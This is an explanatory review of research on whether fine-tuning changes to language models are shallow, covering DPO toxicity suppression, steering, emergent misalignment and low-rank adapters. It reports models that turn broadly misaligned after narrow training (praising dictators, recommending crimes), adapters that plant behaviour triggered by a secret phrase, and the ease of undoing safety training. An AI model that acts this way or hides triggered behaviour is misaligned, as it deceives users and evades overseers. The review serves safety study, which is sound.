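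Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it is active, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. The function $\sigma$ turns most negative numbers into something close to zero. Some value vectors made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of these from the last layer's activations lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but left those value vectors almost unchanged. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Small changes throughout the network shifted the activations that reach the toxic neurons, so those neurons responded less strongly and were active less often.

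Suppose, for example, that a toxic neuron has the key $k = (2, -1)$ and receives the input $x = (1, 1.5)$. The dot product is 0.5, so the neuron is active. If training in earlier layers shifts the input by $(-0.2, 0.2)$, the neuron receives $(0.8, 1.7)$ and the dot product falls to $-0.1$. The neuron now adds almost nothing, although its key and value haven't changed. Reversing the shift would make it active again.

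Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, and they report a simple way to bring the toxicity back. This is good evidence that a small change can leave an old ability intact. But the shift came from many layers, so the result is not evidence about localized changes. A change can apparently be easy to undo even when it is spread throughout the network. The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of behaviour, so larger models with longer training may differ.

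### How much information it takes to adapt a model

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* approaches superficiality from the amount of information that a model needs to do a task well. Its measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

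Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score to reach, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model's weights $\theta$ without counting them toward its length. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones that contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples with an instruction to fine-tune on them, or the weights of an adapter. They did not count standard software libraries towards a program's length. TinyLoRA's 26-byte update would be a short program of the last kind, not counting the code needed to apply it.

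Very short programs were often enough for good scores. The pretrained Olmo3-32B solved 72.2% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), and 78.4% with one of 151 kilobytes. A program of about 500 bytes raised Olmo3-7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale.

Reaching a pretrained model's best score could take much more. The table shows the approximate length at which the scores stopped improving.

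| Pretrained model and task | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, school mathematics | 67.6% | 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo3-7B, following instructions | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3-3B, school mathematics | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |

The last figure is about the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight. After the developers' post-training, anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. SmolLM3's best mathematics score also rose to 82.8%. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it accessible with very little extra information.

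The fall in program length does not show how much post-training added. The post-trained weights don't count toward the program's length, so the length measures only what remains to be specified after post-training. Post-training for both models also included training data for the mathematics and instruction tasks, which may explain part of the fall. Each length is also only an upper limit on the information the task needs, since a shorter program may exist that wasn't found.

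This definition helps with the dispute over whether a few examples are enough to tune a model. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that accuracy kept improving with more data. That is compatible with short programs reaching a good score, because a higher score can need a longer program. The researchers who proposed the definition chose not to set a limit on how long a program can be and still count as superficial.

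Program length is also separate from where the weights change. A short program can fine-tune a model on a few examples, which could change every weight. Even a heavily compressed weight difference can be longer than such a program. At one bit per weight, the difference for SmolLM3 would take about 3 billion bits, while the full dataset for the mathematics task takes about 30 million.

### How one added vector can change later layers

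A small change can have large effects, because every later layer processes the result. The simplest case is steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations at one layer. Xu and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to changing the layer's bias from $b$ to $b + mv$, where $v$ is the added vector and $m$ is its strength. A rank-one adapter is similar, except that the strength depends on the input.

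Suppose a model handles requests for advice with two neurons.

1. Neuron A, in layer 11, is active with strength $x + s - 1.5$ if that is positive. The value $x$ is 1 for questions about money and 0 for others, and $s$ is normally 0.
2. Layer 11 adds four times A's strength to a running score $y$ for risky advice, which starts at 0.
3. Neuron B, in layer 12, is active with strength $1 - y$ if that is positive, and makes the model add a warning.

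For a question about money, A normally receives $-0.5$ and stays inactive, so $y = 0$ and B adds a warning. Suppose fine-tuning changes only layer 10, so that it sets $s$ to 1 on every input. For the money question, A then becomes active with strength 0.5, $y$ rises to 2, and B turns off. The model gives risky advice without a warning, even though the weights of layers 11 and 12 are unchanged. For other questions, A receives $-0.5$ and stays inactive, so the model behaves as before.

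The same vector therefore has a large effect on one kind of request and none on another. How far its effects spread depends on which later neurons respond to it, and neither its size nor its rank determines that. If many parts of the network respond to $s$, a very small change can affect nearly everything the model writes.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment may be a real case of this. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 programming answers with hidden security flaws. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

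In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with very small adapters. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights, using a single rank-one adapter with at most a few tens of thousands of trainable parameters. After training on risky financial advice, the model gave many more misaligned answers to eight harmless questions from the original work.

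*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers an explanation for this breadth. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the same 14-billion-parameter model read identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a few directions for each of four subject areas, including code and sports. Directions from different areas overlapped far more than random ones would, which suggests that the model represents a reckless speaker similarly across topics.

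Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

If this explanation is right, the last step of the argument from localization is wrong. Fine-tuning did rely on something the model already had, as the argument assumes, but that is why its effects were broad. A representation of a reckless speaker can apply in almost any conversation, so training that activates it for medical advice can also activate it on other topics.

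The evidence has important limits. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have blocked more than the spread to other topics. Nadaf is the only author and studied only one model. That model was already instruction-tuned, so the directions may not come from pretraining.

### More rank, less misalignment

*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found that lower-rank adapters had broader effects in one setting, so a smaller change is not always a shallower one. Drake and Eberstadt trained LoRA adapters of different ranks on the insecure programming answers and asked Qwen2.5-32B the same eight general questions. The table shows the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned, and the share of coherent answers in ordinary prose that were misaligned.

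| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The second column of percentages matters because models with higher-rank adapters often answered in code, which could have hidden their misalignment. In separate full fine-tuning runs on the same data, the instruction-tuned 32B model gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

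Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to learn the specific habit of writing insecure code, so it uses an existing representation of a misaligned speaker, which fits the training data fairly well. In their account, a higher-rank adapter can learn the specific habit without this shortcut. The shifts in activations were consistent with this explanation. Their cosine similarity with the direction for misaligned answers fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64 and $-0.10$ with full fine-tuning.

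They also tested whether full fine-tuning avoided misalignment because it moved the weights further. When they penalized distance from the original weights, the rate of broad misalignment stayed at about 1% or below. The size of the weight change alone therefore does not explain the difference, although this test used only one training run at each setting.

The relationship with rank did not hold in the smaller 7B and 14B versions, where the misaligned share stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. This doesn't conflict with the rank-one result of Rao and colleagues, who also used a 14B model, because they trained it on financial advice instead of code.

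A high rank doesn't always keep the effects narrow either. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32B model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% after training on good medical advice. They then kept only the strongest components of the weight change, and the misalignment returned gradually as they added more, so it didn't depend on one or two directions. Their explanation is that bad medical advice is closer to general bad behaviour than insecure code is, but they tested it on only a few datasets and one model family.

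### Similar answers from different computations

The counting models show why agreement between two models' answers is weak evidence that they work the same way. In the string "aabbb", one model could find the number of b's by counting them, and another by counting the a's and adding one. Both would answer 3, and they would agree on every string with exactly one more b than a. But for "aabbbbb", the first would answer 5 and the second would answer 3.

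Researchers can also create this problem deliberately. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 4,760 rank-one adapters, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic only after a secret phrase. With one of these adapters, Qwen3-8B answered normally unless the message began with the secret phrase, in which case it compared language models to basketball stars.

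Another model's guesses at the topic, based on the altered models' answers to 20 random questions, averaged only 1.38 on a five-point scale of similarity to the truth. Goel and colleagues then trained a further adapter to make the altered models describe what they had learned, which raised the average to 4.76. The weight difference therefore contained clear information about a behaviour that the answers almost never showed. The method is limited, since an adapter trained to name hidden topics was useless for describing news stories that a model had learned.

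These adapters have the same rank as the one that made the 14B model broadly misaligned, but their effects depend on a single phrase. A rank-one adapter can therefore change behaviour very broadly or very narrowly.

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers without changing how each part of the model works. Suppose one part raises the score for helping by 2.0 and another raises the score for refusing by 1.5, so the model helps. If fine-tuning makes the second part's output 1.5 times as strong, refusing scores 2.25 and the model refuses. Both parts still process the request as they did before, and only their relative influence has changed. In a real example, DPO greatly reduced GPT2-medium's toxic output while leaving the toxic neurons' own weights almost unchanged.

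### Testing each claim separately

People who call a change shallow may mean that it is small, narrow or easy to remove, or that it leaves the model's reasoning unchanged. Each of these claims needs a different test.

| Claim | Test | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| The update is small | Norm or rank of the weight difference, or length of a program that adapts the model | A random update of the same size |
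| Its effects are narrow | Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | A model tuned on similar but harmless data |
| It is easy to remove | Speed of retraining, or removal of a chosen part | A model that never had the old ability, or removal of a random part |
| The reasoning is unchanged | Comparison of internal pathways, with transplants and removals to confirm them | The same intervention on unrelated components |

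A fine-tuned model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on which inputs the tester chooses. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% on a broader set of 48. Either set could miss misalignment that appears only with a hidden trigger. Misaligned answers are good evidence that a change is broad, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it is narrow.

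**Retraining speed** is easy to misread. A model may relearn something quickly because the old ability is still there, because the task is easy to learn from scratch, or because the retraining data differs in some irrelevant way. Rao and colleagues encountered the third case. They first found that only 40 examples of safe financial advice made a misaligned model behave well again, and that it stayed well behaved even after further training on risky advice.

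The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further risky training could make the model misaligned again. The rapid recovery depended mostly on answer length, so it is not good evidence that emergent misalignment is very shallow. Similarly, removing refusals in a few gradient steps shows that they are easy to remove, but the speed alone doesn't show what happened to the processing behind them.

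Removing a chosen part of a model can give different results depending on whether the experimenter edits activations or weights. Nadaf tried several ways to remove the directions linked to emergent misalignment.

| Intervention | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|
| Remove the directions from activations during training | 27.7% of answers to 0% |
| Remove them from activations after training | About a third less misalignment |
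| Block weight updates along them during training | 26.7% to 26.6% |
| Subtract the matching part of the weight change afterwards | No reduction |

Only 0.3% of the weight change matched these directions. The weights that activate a direction can look quite different from the direction itself, just as layer 10 in the earlier example changed how neurons in later layers behaved. Nadaf notes that the failed edits after training all translated the directions into weights in the same basic way, so another method might succeed. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact helped little in choosing where to edit it.

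The kind of intervention on the activations also matters. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7B model's activations away from its misaligned direction while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, and misalignment roughly doubled, from 24% to 50%. They think training compensated for the push by making the model use the direction more strongly. When they instead removed the direction from a 32B model after training, misalignment fell from about 21% to 10%.

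**Comparing internal pathways** is the most direct way to find out whether a model's reasoning changed, but also the hardest. It requires identifying which components affect one another in each model, then checking that copying or removing those components has the expected effect. The attention patterns in the compiled counting model were easy to interpret because the researchers had written its program themselves. For a pretrained language model, they would first have to work out the original pathway.
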